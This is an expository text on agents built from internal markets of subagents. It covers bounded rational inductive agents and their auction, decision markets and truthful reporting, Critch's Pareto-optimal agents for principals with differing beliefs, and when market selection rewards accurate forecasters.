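Even if a logical inductor ran instantly, it would not be an agent. It doesn't choose which questions to work on, so it may work on π while the robot waits for a route. Its traders have forecasts and budgets but no goals, and their wealth affects only prices. If the price of "there is a route shorter than 500 metres" is 0.7, nothing in the market determines whether the robot should set out now or keep calculating.

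## From forecasts to choices: bounded rational inductive agents

The obvious way to turn a market of forecasts into an agent is to let traders bet on what each option would earn, then have the agent take the option with the highest price. Because the agent takes only one option, nobody finds out what the others would have earned, so the market has to cancel the bets on them and return the stakes.

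### Five coins or ten

Suppose the robot must choose every day between delivering a letter worth 5 coins and one worth 10. A trader with 90 per cent of the wealth correctly forecasts 5 for the first letter but wrongly forecasts 0 for the second. The other traders get both right. If each price is the average forecast weighted by wealth, as among Kelly bettors, the first letter has a price of 5 and the second a price of 1, so the robot delivers the first. The market cancels the bets on the second letter because it wasn't delivered. The rich trader therefore loses no wealth to the others for its mistake, and the robot makes the same choice the next day.

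Prices can meet the logical induction criterion and still lead an agent to take the 5 forever, because nobody can exploit a wrong price if the market always cancels the bets on it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) credits Scott Garrabrant with pointing out that maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities fails for this kind of reason.

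A single delivery of the second letter would ruin the rich trader. The usual remedy is to take every option occasionally, say with probability 1 in 1,000. The robot then learns to deliver the second letter nearly always, but it also keeps taking each bad option about once in 1,000 decisions. If one option is to drive down the stairs, the robot does so about 1,000 times in a million decisions.

Random trials can also mislead an agent when its reward depends on what others expect it to do. Suppose the robot earns a daily bonus of 100 coins multiplied by the market's probability that it would take the 5. If it always took the 5, it would earn nearly 105 coins a day. But a random trial doesn't change the forecast made beforehand, so the day's bonus is the same either way and taking the 10 earns 5 coins more. The robot learns to take the 10, the bonus shrinks to almost nothing, and it ends up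 with little more than 10 coins a day.

### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed markets of this kind for human experts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a decision market as a prediction market for each action, together with a rule that turns the forecasts into a decision. The simplest rule is to always take the action with the best forecast.

Cancelled bets give self-interested experts a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers, A or B, is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60 per cent chance and B an 80 per cent chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70 and 80. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the report improved only the forecast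 for A. If the expert instead pushes the forecast for B below 70, the manager hires A, the expert collects the reward for improving A's forecast, and nobody checks the false forecast for B.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can strictly reward honesty only if the decision maker takes every action with some positive probability. If an action is never taken, its forecast can't affect anyone's expected payment. If every action has some chance, the market can strictly reward honesty by dividing the expert's score by the probability of the chosen action. For example, if the manager hires A with a probability of 1 per cent, the expert's score for A is multiplied by 100 when A is hired. On average, each forecast then earns what it would if the manager were certain to hire that developer, so the expert has no reason to influence the choice.

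This works only for experts who care about their average payment, and the decision maker's maximum possible payment grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that deliberately taking actions with poor forecasts is inefficient. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real decisions with such markets as generally "a hard problem".

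The designer of an internal market can write subagents that don't scheme, but a market that rewards winning bets would still enrich a program whose mistaken forecast for B happened to get A hired.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what a decision maker can learn from an expert if she always follows the expert's recommendation instead of choosing at random. They prove that she can reward honesty about the recommendation and its expected utility, but not about anything else that will happen. Suppose the best action leads to one of four equally likely outcomes, and another action certainly leads to a bad outcome. Under a standard scoring rule, an honest forecast earns 1/4 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one.

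Their solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the project. If each further share costs more, the expert buys until the price reaches what they think a share is worth. This reveals the expected utility. The expert must not be able to sell shares short, since they could then profit from the project's failure. One drawback is that the scheme can't pay experts according to how much they change the decision, so an expert with useless information may also profit.

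### Recommendations with promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer build an agent from reports of the same form. The agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a finite set of options and a reward between 0 and 1. Its subagents are programs called hypotheses. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent as a whole also picks an option and estimates its reward. The theory defines a reward only for the option taken, so there is no need to determine what another option would have earned.

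They call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- **No lasting overestimation.** The average amount by which its estimates exceed its rewards tends to zero or less.
- **A fair test for every hypothesis.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must test it by taking options it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over these tests. To justify rejecting the hypothesis again and again, the record must fall without limit.

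The second condition covers every hypothesis in a chosen class, typically all programs that run within a certain time limit.

These conditions solve the problem of the two letters. The rewards are scaled to 0.5 for the first letter and 1 for the second, and one hypothesis recommends the second letter and promises 1. The second letter always earns that reward, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero, and the agent can estimate less than 1 only a finite number of times. Since the agent also may not overestimate for long, it must earn almost 1 on average, which requires delivering the second letter nearly every time.

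The promises are necessary because average rewards alone can be misleading. Suppose one hypothesis always picks the best option, while another picks the worst option worth more than 0.5 if there is one. If the agent tests the first on days when nothing is worth more than 0.5 and the second on days when something is, the second will have the higher average even though the first makes better choices. Promises help correct for this because they take into account the options available each day.

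### An auction that meets the criterion

Oesterheld and colleagues meet both conditions with an auction for each decision. A hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its entire wealth if that is less. The highest bidder's recommendation becomes the agent's choice, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate. The winner's wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth + allowance + reward − bid

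A hypothesis that falls short of its promise loses wealth and can bid less in future. Unlike in the Hayek machine, nobody receives the bid, because the theory treats each decision separately.

Every hypothesis receives the allowance, whether it wins or not. In one version, hypothesis i gets 1/(n × i²) at decision n. The designer can use other amounts, provided that each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit and the average payout per decision shrinks to zero. The second condition means that unearned money, which ruined cooperation in Hayek3, becomes negligible compared with the number of decisions.

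The proof that this works is short:

1. The winner's loss equals the agent's overestimate. No hypothesis's wealth can fall below zero, so the total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, and its average tends to zero or less.
2. A hypothesis that never wins saves its allowance until it can afford any promise. If it then promises more than anyone else bids, it wins and gets its test.
3. Whenever the agent rejects a hypothesis, the hypothesis has less wealth than it promised, and therefore less than 1. If this keeps happening although its total allowance grows without limit, it must have lost the rest in tests, so its record falls without limit.

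The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, because it has to run a slowly growing number of them. The extra time is unavoidable, because if the agent ran within its hypotheses' time limit, some hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent could never test that hypothesis, because it would never take the recommended option.

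### Random payoffs and paradoxical offers

If one option guarantees a reward that the hypotheses can calculate, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the long run. The same is true of a lottery with a known average. If a lottery pays 0.6 on average, a hypothesis that promises 0.59 has a growing surplus in its tests, so the agent can't keep rejecting it.

A bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1 works the same way as a truly random lottery, as long as the agent can't predict such digits better than chance. The agent learns to take the bet when the other option pays less than 0.5 and to refuse it when the other option pays more.

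The theory also handles options whose value depends on the agent's own choice. In one example, the first option pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew everything its program implied would know which option it would take and would then prefer the other, which is a contradiction. An inductive agent learns to take the first option because the second has paid nothing whenever the agent took it.

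That agent does badly by regret, a common standard in learning theory, because the option it refused would have given it 1. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that regret is the wrong standard. They use a version of Newcomb's problem, in which the environment predicts the agent's choice. If the agent takes option 1 with probability p, option 1 is worth 0.25 + p/2 and option 2 is worth p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 0.75 but has regret, because option 2 would have given it 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but gets only 0.25, so minimizing regret leads to the lowest reward. An inductive agent that doesn't randomize learns to take option 1.

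### When two such agents play a game

Oesterheld and colleagues also let two inductive agents play against each other. Suppose each can cooperate or betray. Each earns 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both betray, while a lone betrayer earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Betraying always earns at least 0.3, so neither agent can average less than that in the long run. A pair of inductive agents can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than 0.3 on average, including cooperation in nearly every round.

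This differs from the familiar result that players cooperate in a repeated game for fear of later punishment, because inductive agents aim only for the reward of the current round. The proof constructs two agents that cooperate in almost every round and estimate a reward of, for example, 0.6. Each agent tests hypotheses only in rare rounds when the other plays the action that hurts it most. A hypothesis that recommends betrayal and promises 1 gets only 0.3 in these tests, so the agent can keep rejecting it and cooperating.

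The same tests discredit a hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 0.7. It would be right in nearly every round, but it gets nothing when the agent tests it. The criterion evidently doesn't require tests to be representative. The two agents' schedules also have to match, and the proof supplies matching ones without showing that two agents built from separate auctions would come to cooperate. The theorem also allows pairs that betray each other in 99 rounds out of 100.

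### Slow tests and short sight

All these results hold in the limit of infinitely many decisions. How long the agent takes to learn depends on the allowance. Suppose one hypothesis bids 0.5 for the first letter and wins every day until a better hypothesis, which recommends the second letter, can outbid it. The table gives the delay if the better hypothesis is fifth or tenth on the list. The last column gives the most decisions that hypotheses that never earn anything, such as those that recommend the stairs, can win in total against a steady bid of 0.5.

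| Allowance for hypothesis i at decision n | Delay if fifth | Delay if tenth | Worthless wins in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | about 150,000 decisions | about 3 × 10²¹ decisions | 47 |
| 1/(√n × i²) | about 50 decisions | about 660 decisions | about 6,600 |

A larger allowance helps the agent find good hypotheses sooner but also leads to more bad trials. The auction still has to explore, so bad trials never stop, but they become rarer over time. This is its advantage over making random choices at a fixed rate.

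Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could give the agent's estimates the kind of coherence that logical inductors have, and whether play between such agents converges to the standard equilibria of game theory. They also ask whether the theory can help build better practical systems, but report no experiments.

The criterion also ignores how a decision affects later ones. It treats a fall down the stairs as a single reward of 0, even if the fall wrecks the robot. When the battery is low, a hypothesis that recommends charging can accurately promise only the immediate reward of 0, so it loses to any hypothesis that promises more. In the Hayek machine, the next owner would pay for the charged robot. Oesterheld and colleagues mention in a footnote that auctions for combinations of decisions might allow an agent to plan across them, but they don't develop the idea.

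## Principals with different beliefs: control shifts to the better predictor

The hypotheses in an inductive agent disagree about which option will earn the most, but they all pursue the same reward. Other agents must act for several principals, parties with their own beliefs and goals, who want different things. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked what two principals should tell a jointly owned agent to do. His examples range from a couple with a household robot to two nations with a powerful AI system. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built on this work and tested it in a simulated world. Each principal's goals carry a weight in the agent's decisions, and the weights rise and fall as wealth does in a market, although the design has no currency or bidding.

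### One policy for two outlooks

The agent makes a fixed number of decisions, receives an observation before each one, and remembers everything it has seen and done. Each principal has a utility function, which scores every possible course of events, and its own probabilities for how the world works and what the agent will observe. The principals choose a complete policy before the agent starts, and each judges the policy by its own probabilities. Critch wants the policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other.

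Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will watch the weather for three days and then divide a cake. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice puts the chance of rain on each day at 0.9, and Bob puts it at 0.5. Neither cares about the weather itself.

### Where the shifting weights come from

The result follows in three steps:

1. Every policy has two scores, Alice's expected utility and Bob's. The robot may pick between policies at random before it starts, so any average of two available pairs of scores is also available. On a graph, the pairs fill a region without dents.
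2. A Pareto optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of that region. Since the edge has no dents, a straight line can touch the region there without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives two starting weights, and the policy maximizes the sum of the two expected utilities multiplied by these weights.
3. An expected utility adds up what happens after each possible history, in proportion to the history's probability. The robot's choice after a history h affects only what can follow h. After h, it must therefore choose the action that maximizes:

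Alice's weight × P_A(h) × (Alice's expected utility after h) + Bob's weight × P_B(h) × (Bob's expected utility after h)

Here P_A(h) and P_B(h) are the probabilities that Alice and Bob assigned beforehand to the observations in h, given the robot's actions. Each principal's weight is multiplied by the probability they assigned to what the robot has since observed. The same holds for more than two principals.

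If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5, one rainy day multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.5, which gives 0.45 and 0.25. Only the ratio matters, so we can rescale the weights to sum to 1, which gives 0.64 and 0.36. Kelly bettors' shares of wealth change by the same calculation. The table shows the weights after three days.

| Rainy days | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Cake |
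|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 12.5% | 0.85 | 0.15 | all to Alice |
| 2 | 24.3% | 37.5% | 0.39 | 0.61 | half each |
| 1 | 2.7% | 37.5% | 0.07 | 0.93 | all to Bob |
| 0 | 0.1% | 12.5% | 0.01 | 0.99 | all to Bob |

With these utilities, the robot halves the cake even when the weights are unequal, as long as neither exceeds two thirds. A small disagreement may therefore change the weights without changing what the robot does.

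The formula also keeps the two sets of beliefs separate. The robot uses Alice's probabilities to judge how an action would serve her, and Bob's to judge how it would serve him. It never needs a single forecast of its own, whereas a market of Kelly bettors produces a single price.

### A bet without money

Alice expects a utility of 26.7 from this policy and Bob expects 22.5. If the robot halved the cake, each would get 20. Both prefer the policy because Alice thinks three rainy days are likely and Bob thinks they are not. The policy works as a bet with the robot's service as the stake, so no money has to change hands. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares it to a 100-dollar bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year doesn't affect either person's plans, but it matters to whoever holds the stakes. A Pareto optimal agent holds the stakes at every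 step, and Critch describes its policy as one that leaves no further bet it could settle that both principals would want.

An agent with fixed weights can't do this. In Critch's example, Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. If Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 27. With fixed weights, the robot ignores the colour unless two divisions tie, in which case it can use the colour to choose between them. Critch shows that at least one principal then expects 20 or less, whatever the weights. Fixed weights are enough only when the principals share the same beliefs, which is the case John Harsanyi's theorem on combining utilities covers.

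The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, and serving Alice while ignoring Bob is also Pareto optimal. Even equal weights may not satisfy both principals. If the robot in the rain example divided the cake after only one day, Alice would get half after rain and nothing after a dry day. Under her own beliefs that is worth 18, so she would rather halve the cake. Critch lists this among the problems his result leaves open, since each principal will compare the policy with what it could get by walking away.

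### The experiment on the frozen lake

Desai and colleagues built such an agent for a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard test world in which an agent crosses a grid of squares to reach a goal. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice is slippery, so that with probability 0.2 a move fails and takes the agent to a neighbouring square instead.

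In a world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the ratio of Principal 2's weight to Principal 1's by 0.8. After eight moves, the ratio was about a sixth of its starting value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In the slippery world, the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

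The team also tested when the losing principal might be tempted to end the cooperation. From each position the agent passed through, they ran 100 simulations in the world as that principal believed it to be. Principal 2 kept expecting a good chance of success until the agent turned, and then its expected reward fell sharply. Principal 1 stopped expecting success after the first slip.

These runs confirm that the agent behaves as the theorem requires, but they don't test whether real principals would accept the arrangement or stick to it. In the reviews the NeurIPS conference published with the paper, one referee pointed out that the agent always knew its position, although the theory is designed for agents that see only part of the world. Another objected to calling the method reinforcement learning, because the agent calculated its policy from models it already had.

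### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Pareto optimality assumes that a policy is better if both principals prefer it. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) rejects this assumption for cases where people have conflicting reasons for the same preference. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group hopes the traffic will end a way of life it considers backward. The other group values that way of life and expects the bridge to add only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an international organization shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build the bridge.

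He calls this spurious unanimity. Suppose two people disagree about how likely some event is and rank two outcomes in opposite ways. Then there is a bet they both want, which gives each person their preferred outcome in the case that person thinks likelier. Under Mongin's standard assumptions about rational choice, any difference in their probabilities is enough to produce infinitely many such cases. The policies for dividing the cake are bets of this kind.

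Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give a harsher example in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, where two gentlemen agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. Both therefore prefer to fight, although their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100 per cent. Gilboa and his co-authors would count unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities relevant to the choice. They prove that the group's beliefs must then be a weighted sum of its members' beliefs, and its utility a weighted sum of their utilities. With equal weights on the two utilities, the robot would then halve the cake whatever the weather.

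Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) later proposed a weaker condition in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They argue that beliefs can be wrong, unlike tastes, and they accept a unanimous preference if some single belief would justify it for everybody. The bet on the colour of the cake fails this test because Alice should prefer it to an even split only if the chance of red is at least two thirds, and Bob only if it is at most one third.

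In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Critch said he never meant the theorem as advice. He called the result "not normative" and partly a negative one, because the behaviour it describes can turn out badly. He thinks Pareto optimality matters because negotiations can fail. If a plan could be improved for one side without making the other worse off, the first side may walk away needlessly. He worries that companies or countries will fight over AI systems because they can't agree to share them.

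This reply explains why two wary parties might sign such a policy, but it gives an outsider who has to choose for them no reason to impose it. Mongin's objection still holds in that case.

### What a bad forecast costs

A principal with poor beliefs loses a little control at every step, and it may have joined only because of those beliefs. Critch told Filan that if his work did harm, it would most likely be because someone adopted the formula, everybody signed up eagerly, and those with mistaken beliefs ended up badly off. He described a trade-off between fairness and cooperation and said he had no theorem for the right balance. A NeurIPS referee doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair plan to one that favours the other side.

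Principal 1's sudden loss on the ice is the easiest to prevent. If Principal 1 had given a slip a probability of 1 per cent instead of zero, one slip would have cut its relative weight to a twentieth of its previous value, and about 14 successful moves would have restored it. But a principal can also lose slowly even when its forecast is at least as close to the truth as its rival's, as Barometer did among the Kelly bettors. Bob ends up in control if it rains on 70 per cent of days.

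A guaranteed minimum weight would protect the loser. But if neither weight could fall below 0.35, the robot would halve the cake every time, and Alice and Bob would both expect less than they do from the bet. Without such a guarantee, the loser has a strong reason to back out. Critch and Russell note that the arrangement helps only if the principals are still willing to uphold it after its bets are settled.

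### Reported beliefs and known beliefs

The agent has to learn the principals' beliefs, and a principal can gain by misreporting them. In the coloured cake example, suppose Alice, who is 90 per cent sure of red, reports only 50 per cent, while Bob is honest. If the cake looks red, her weight is 0.83 and she still gets all of it. If it looks green, her weight is 0.36 instead of 0.10, so she gets half instead of nothing. Her expected utility rises from 27 to 29, while Bob's falls from 27 to 18, below what an even split would give him. The example contradicts one NeurIPS referee, who thought that the formula removes the problem of dishonest reports because it rewards whoever explains the observations best. Critch treats honest reporting as an open problem. He also expects principals to exaggerate their alternatives to a deal so that they can bargain for a higher starting weight.

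The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, an assumption Critch calls critical. If Bob has seen a weather report that Alice hasn't, his forecast is evidence, and she should revise her own before betting against it. Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same prior can't knowingly keep disagreeing. Critch told Filan that a shared prior is extremely unrealistic, given how much people differ in genes and culture.

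He was equally doubtful that people ever fully know what they disagree about. Two people might dispute whether a loss of privacy causes distress, for example, without noticing that they mean different things by distress. In his experience, longer discussion always uncovers some confusion or missing information. This doubt weakens his own theorem, which assumes that the principals have finished that discussion. He would like to see mechanisms that help the parties controlling an AI system share information, and he suggests that Alice might give up some of her weight in return for what Bob knows.

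### When the principals are parts of one agent

Some of these difficulties shrink if Alice and Bob are programs inside one robot. The designer can write their probabilities into the code, where both programs and the agent can read them. But if the programs learn their own forecasts, honesty becomes a problem again, because a program may gain weight by shading its reports as Alice did.

The main reason for letting the weights on goals shift largely disappears with subagents, because they don't have to consent and usually can't leave. A designer with a settled purpose can let trust move to the better forecaster while keeping the weights on goals fixed. After three rainy days, the robot would rely mostly on Alice's forecasts but still give her goals and Bob's equal weight. Otherwise, a subagent that keeps the battery charged could lose its influence because it is bad at predicting rain.

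Shifting the goals makes sense if each subagent combines a guess about the facts with a guess about what the agent ought to want, and the two guesses tend to be right together. Critch's proof links them with an imaginary hidden coin, which decides whether Alice or Bob is right about both the facts and the goals. The agent's weights are its probabilities for how the coin landed. Critch suggests that a person who in effect acts for several such outlooks might experience the shift as discovering the answer to a moral question. For most subagents, the link between accurate predictions and correct goals would need to be justified, because a program's success in predicting rain is rarely evidence about which letter the robot should deliver.

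## Which subagents end up with the wealth

Every internal market relies on wealth as a record of how good each subagent is. Economists have long asked when this works in financial markets. The market selection hypothesis claims that trade shifts wealth towards people with accurate beliefs until prices reflect those beliefs. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces it to arguments from the 1950s and 1960s about firms and investors. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a firm can survive without knowing why its policy is profitable. He compared firms only with their actual rivals: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." Later work found that the hypothesis holds only under certain conditions, and that a trader with good information may still fail by using it badly.

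### How a well-informed subagent goes broke

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and subagents can bet on it at even money. The table compares four of them.

| Believed chance of heads | Share of wealth staked on heads | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 20% | ruined by the first tails |
| 60% | 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 60% | 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
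| 55% | 10% | 2% | 1.5% |

The last subagent is wrong about the coin but stakes the Kelly amount for its belief. Its long-run growth is 0.6 × ln 1.1 + 0.4 × ln 0.9, or about 0.015 a round. The first two know the true odds but lose their money because they stake too much. At even money, anyone who stakes more than about 39 per cent of their wealth on this coin each round loses in the long run. If the even odds come from a very rich subagent that thinks the coin is fair, the subagent that stakes half its wealth gradually loses its money to a worse forecaster.

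Having many reckless subagents only postpones their ruin. If 1,000 subagents each stake everything on a separate coin of this kind, about six still have money after ten rounds. Each of these is 1,024 times richer than at the start, so the group has about six times its original wealth. A system that copied its richest subagents then would copy the reckless ones. After 20 rounds, there is only a 4 per cent chance that any of the 1,000 has money left. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, make this point against economists who had argued that badly informed traders could thrive as a group even if each one eventually fails. Those economists reached their conclusion by letting the number of traders go to infinity before the number of rounds. With any fixed number of traders, the group's share of wealth goes to zero as the rounds continue.

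### When accuracy decides

*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarizes an early result by Blume and Easley (1992). When all traders save by the same rule, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their next wealth eventually hold all the wealth. If no trader does this, the richest traders need not be those who make the most accurate predictions.

Sandroni and, more generally, Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied traders who also choose how much to consume. They found that accuracy decides who survives, whatever the traders' attitudes to risk, if three conditions hold:

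- Markets are complete, so traders can bet on every possible outcome separately.
- All traders are equally patient, meaning that they discount future consumption at the same rate.
- Total wealth is bounded, so the amount available to consume neither grows without limit nor shrinks to nothing.

The models also assume that a trader with almost no wealth would give up almost anything for one more coin. No trader in these models stakes all its wealth, so the first subagent in the table could not appear in them.

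Accuracy wins because complete markets allow bets on whole sequences of outcomes. A trader who puts the chance of rain at 40 per cent every day is practically certain that it will rain on about 40 per cent of days in the long run, so he is willing to sell his claims on any future in which it rains on 60 per cent of days. If the true figure is 60 per cent, he has sold his claims to wealth in the kind of future that actually happens.

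Blume and Easley's 2008 survey combines accuracy and patience in a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − distance of beliefs from the truth

A trader's index is the natural logarithm of its discount factor minus the distance of its forecasts from the truth. The distance is the average extra log loss per round compared with a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually loses its share of the wealth. For a trader with logarithmic utility, the discount factor is also the share of wealth saved each round. Suppose it rains on 60 per cent of days. Almanac, which forecasts 40 per cent, has a distance of 0.081, while a perfect forecaster has a distance of zero. If Almanac saves 99 per cent of its wealth each day and the perfect forecaster saves 90 per cent, their indices are −0.091 and −0.105. Almanac ends up with all the wealth,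 and the price settles at its incorrect forecast of 40 per cent.

Subagents don't usually consume anything, but taxes and rents can have the same effect as impatience. Under the Hayek machine's tax on computation, a program that computes longer to reach a better estimate keeps less of its money. Without consumption, attitudes to risk also matter again, because the later results depend on traders adjusting their saving to their attitudes to risk. If every subagent keeps its winnings, the 1992 result applies, and a designer has to control how subagents stake their money as well as what they believe.

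Even subagents that all learn the truth may not all survive. Blume and Easley compare Bayesian traders who must estimate different numbers of unknown quantities. Each extra unknown slows learning a little, and the disadvantage grows with half the logarithm of the number of rounds. With logarithmic utility, one extra unknown therefore cuts a trader's wealth relative to its rival's by a factor of about ten between round 100 and round 10,000. In a stable world, selection favours the subagent with the fewest unknowns to estimate, even if a more flexible one would cope better if the world changed.

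### When the conditions fail

Incomplete markets can ruin an accurate trader by leaving no way to bet against a mistaken one. In an example from the survey, two traders save by buying the same asset. One correctly expects to double her money each round, while the other expects to triple his. He saves more because saving looks more rewarding to him. Her share of their joint wealth falls from a half in round 1 to 2.5 per cent in round 10. In a more complicated version, adding a bet on the return ruins the optimist instead.

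Internal markets often lack bets that move wealth from subagents that are wrong to subagents that are right. For example, if bets on an option are cancelled when the agent doesn't take it, a rich trader can stay wrong about that option without losing money. In an auction for control, a subagent that expects the winner to fail can decline to buy, but it can't profit from its forecast.

When total wealth grows, the survival index again depends on attitudes to risk. Suppose one trader knows that a coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads and has logarithmic utility, while another, equally patient, believes the chance is 55 per cent and has square-root utility. The second trader's beliefs are at a distance of only 0.005 from the truth, but in an economy of constant size that trader vanishes. If total consumption grows by more than about 1 per cent a round, the second trader takes over instead,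 because square-root utility makes a trader more willing to postpone consumption. Blume and Easley point out that this would happen even in an economy without risk. A subagent that never consumes has nothing to postpone, so this failure is less of a concern inside an agent than missing bets.

Selection has a further limit even when all three conditions hold. According to Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, market prices in the long run are no more accurate than the beliefs of the fittest trader. If two traders are equally far from the truth, there may be no winner. Suppose a coin is fair and two equally patient traders put the chance of heads at 40 and 60 per cent. Each will hold nearly all the wealth at some times and almost none at others, and the price will keep moving between their beliefs without settling on 50, even though the average of the two was right from the start.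 *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* similarly objects that a market loses the benefit of averaging opposite biases when it selects its single most accurate member.

These theorems describe traders who bet, but subagents that buy control and sell the results are more like firms, and the theorems about firms are weaker. Blume and Easley's 2007 article reports their finding that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because a firm's profit depends on prices, and prices depend on which firms have capital. It also describes work by Dutta and Radner on firms that maximize the expected value of their dividends. Such firms keep only limited reserves, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts them.

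### Prices under other attitudes to risk

A subagent's attitude to risk also determines how much its wealth affects the price. In the example of the crate in the corridor, three subagents hold 60, 30 and 10 coins and put the chance of a crate at 20, 50 and 90 per cent. If they are Kelly bettors, the price is 0.36. Storkey (2011) works out what happens with other utility functions in *Machine Learning Markets*.

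If subagents care only about expected wealth, each stakes everything on the side that looks underpriced. The stakes here balance at a price of 0.40, where 40 coins back the crate and 60 back a clear corridor. This price depends on how much money is on each side, so it is the same whether the third subagent believes 90 per cent or 60 per cent. Storkey gives the price for many such traders as the median belief weighted by wealth, which would be 0.20 here. At that price, the two subagents with higher forecasts could buy 200 claims with their 40 coins, and the other side would need 160 coins to cover the possible losses but has only 60.

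With exponential utility, how much a subagent bets doesn't depend on its wealth. The price is then a geometric average that weights every subagent equally, so the subagent with 10 coins has as much influence as the one with 60. In this case the price is 0.57. Wealth can therefore move to good forecasters without improving the market's forecasts.

Isoelastic subagents stake the same share of their wealth however rich they are, so wealth still gives them influence. A parameter η measures their caution, and Kelly bettors have η = 1. *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, Millin and Geras, 2012) shows that a more cautious subagent bets like a Kelly bettor with an "effective belief" between the subagent's belief and the market's. When η is 2, the effective odds are the geometric mean of the subagent's odds and the market's. Wealth still changes by Bayes' rule,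 applied to these effective beliefs.

Storkey and colleagues tested markets of classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. In one market, the subagents were the 20 decision trees of a random forest, a standard method that combines many trees. With a random mix of η values above 1, this market gave better probabilities than the forest on all seven data sets. Isoelastic markets also did better than markets of Kelly bettors. On a letter-recognition task, changing the utility function helped more than redistributing wealth, because most of the trees were about equally good. Redistribution is more useful when some subagents are much worse than others.

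A market can keep opposite biases in balance by having each subagent divide its wealth equally among all the training cases and bet on them at once, rather than one after another. Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 100, and Barometer and Almanac, which forecast 80 and 40 per cent, start with equal wealth. In a sequence of Kelly bets, Almanac would end up with nearly all the wealth. If they bet on all 100 days at once, both finish with what they started with, and the price stays at the correct 0.60. Repeating this process finds the best mixture of forecasters rather than the best single one, but requires a fixed set of training cases.

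In some markets, traders deal with an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by a fixed formula and takes the other side of every trade. Storkey and colleagues cite work by Chen and Wortman Vaughan linking such markets to learning methods whose total loss stays close to that of the best forecaster. Because the market maker can lose money to the traders, their combined wealth may grow even without outside income.

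### Wealth lock-in

A market that selects well in a stable world can be slow to respond when the world changes. Suppose one Kelly bettor, Summer, always puts the chance of rain at 20 per cent, and another, Winter, always puts it at 80 per cent. They start with equal wealth. In the dry season it rains on 20 per cent of days. Each dry day multiplies the ratio of Summer's wealth to Winter's by four, and each rainy day divides it by four. After 100 days, 20 of them rainy, Summer is 4⁶⁰ (about 10³⁶) times as rich as Winter.

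Then the wet season begins, with rain on 80 per cent of days. Winter now recovers at the rate it declined, so it needs another 100 days to catch up with Summer. For most of that time the price stays close to 0.20. The bound on a Kelly market's errors doesn't rule out this delay, because it compares the market with the best single forecaster. Over the 200 days, Summer and Winter do equally badly, and the market is no worse than either. Bayesian updating between the two has the same weakness, because it assumes the best forecaster never changes.

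Many designs make the problem worse by deleting poor subagents. In the Hayek machine, Winter would disappear early in the dry season, and the system would have to rediscover it.

### Remedies and what they cost

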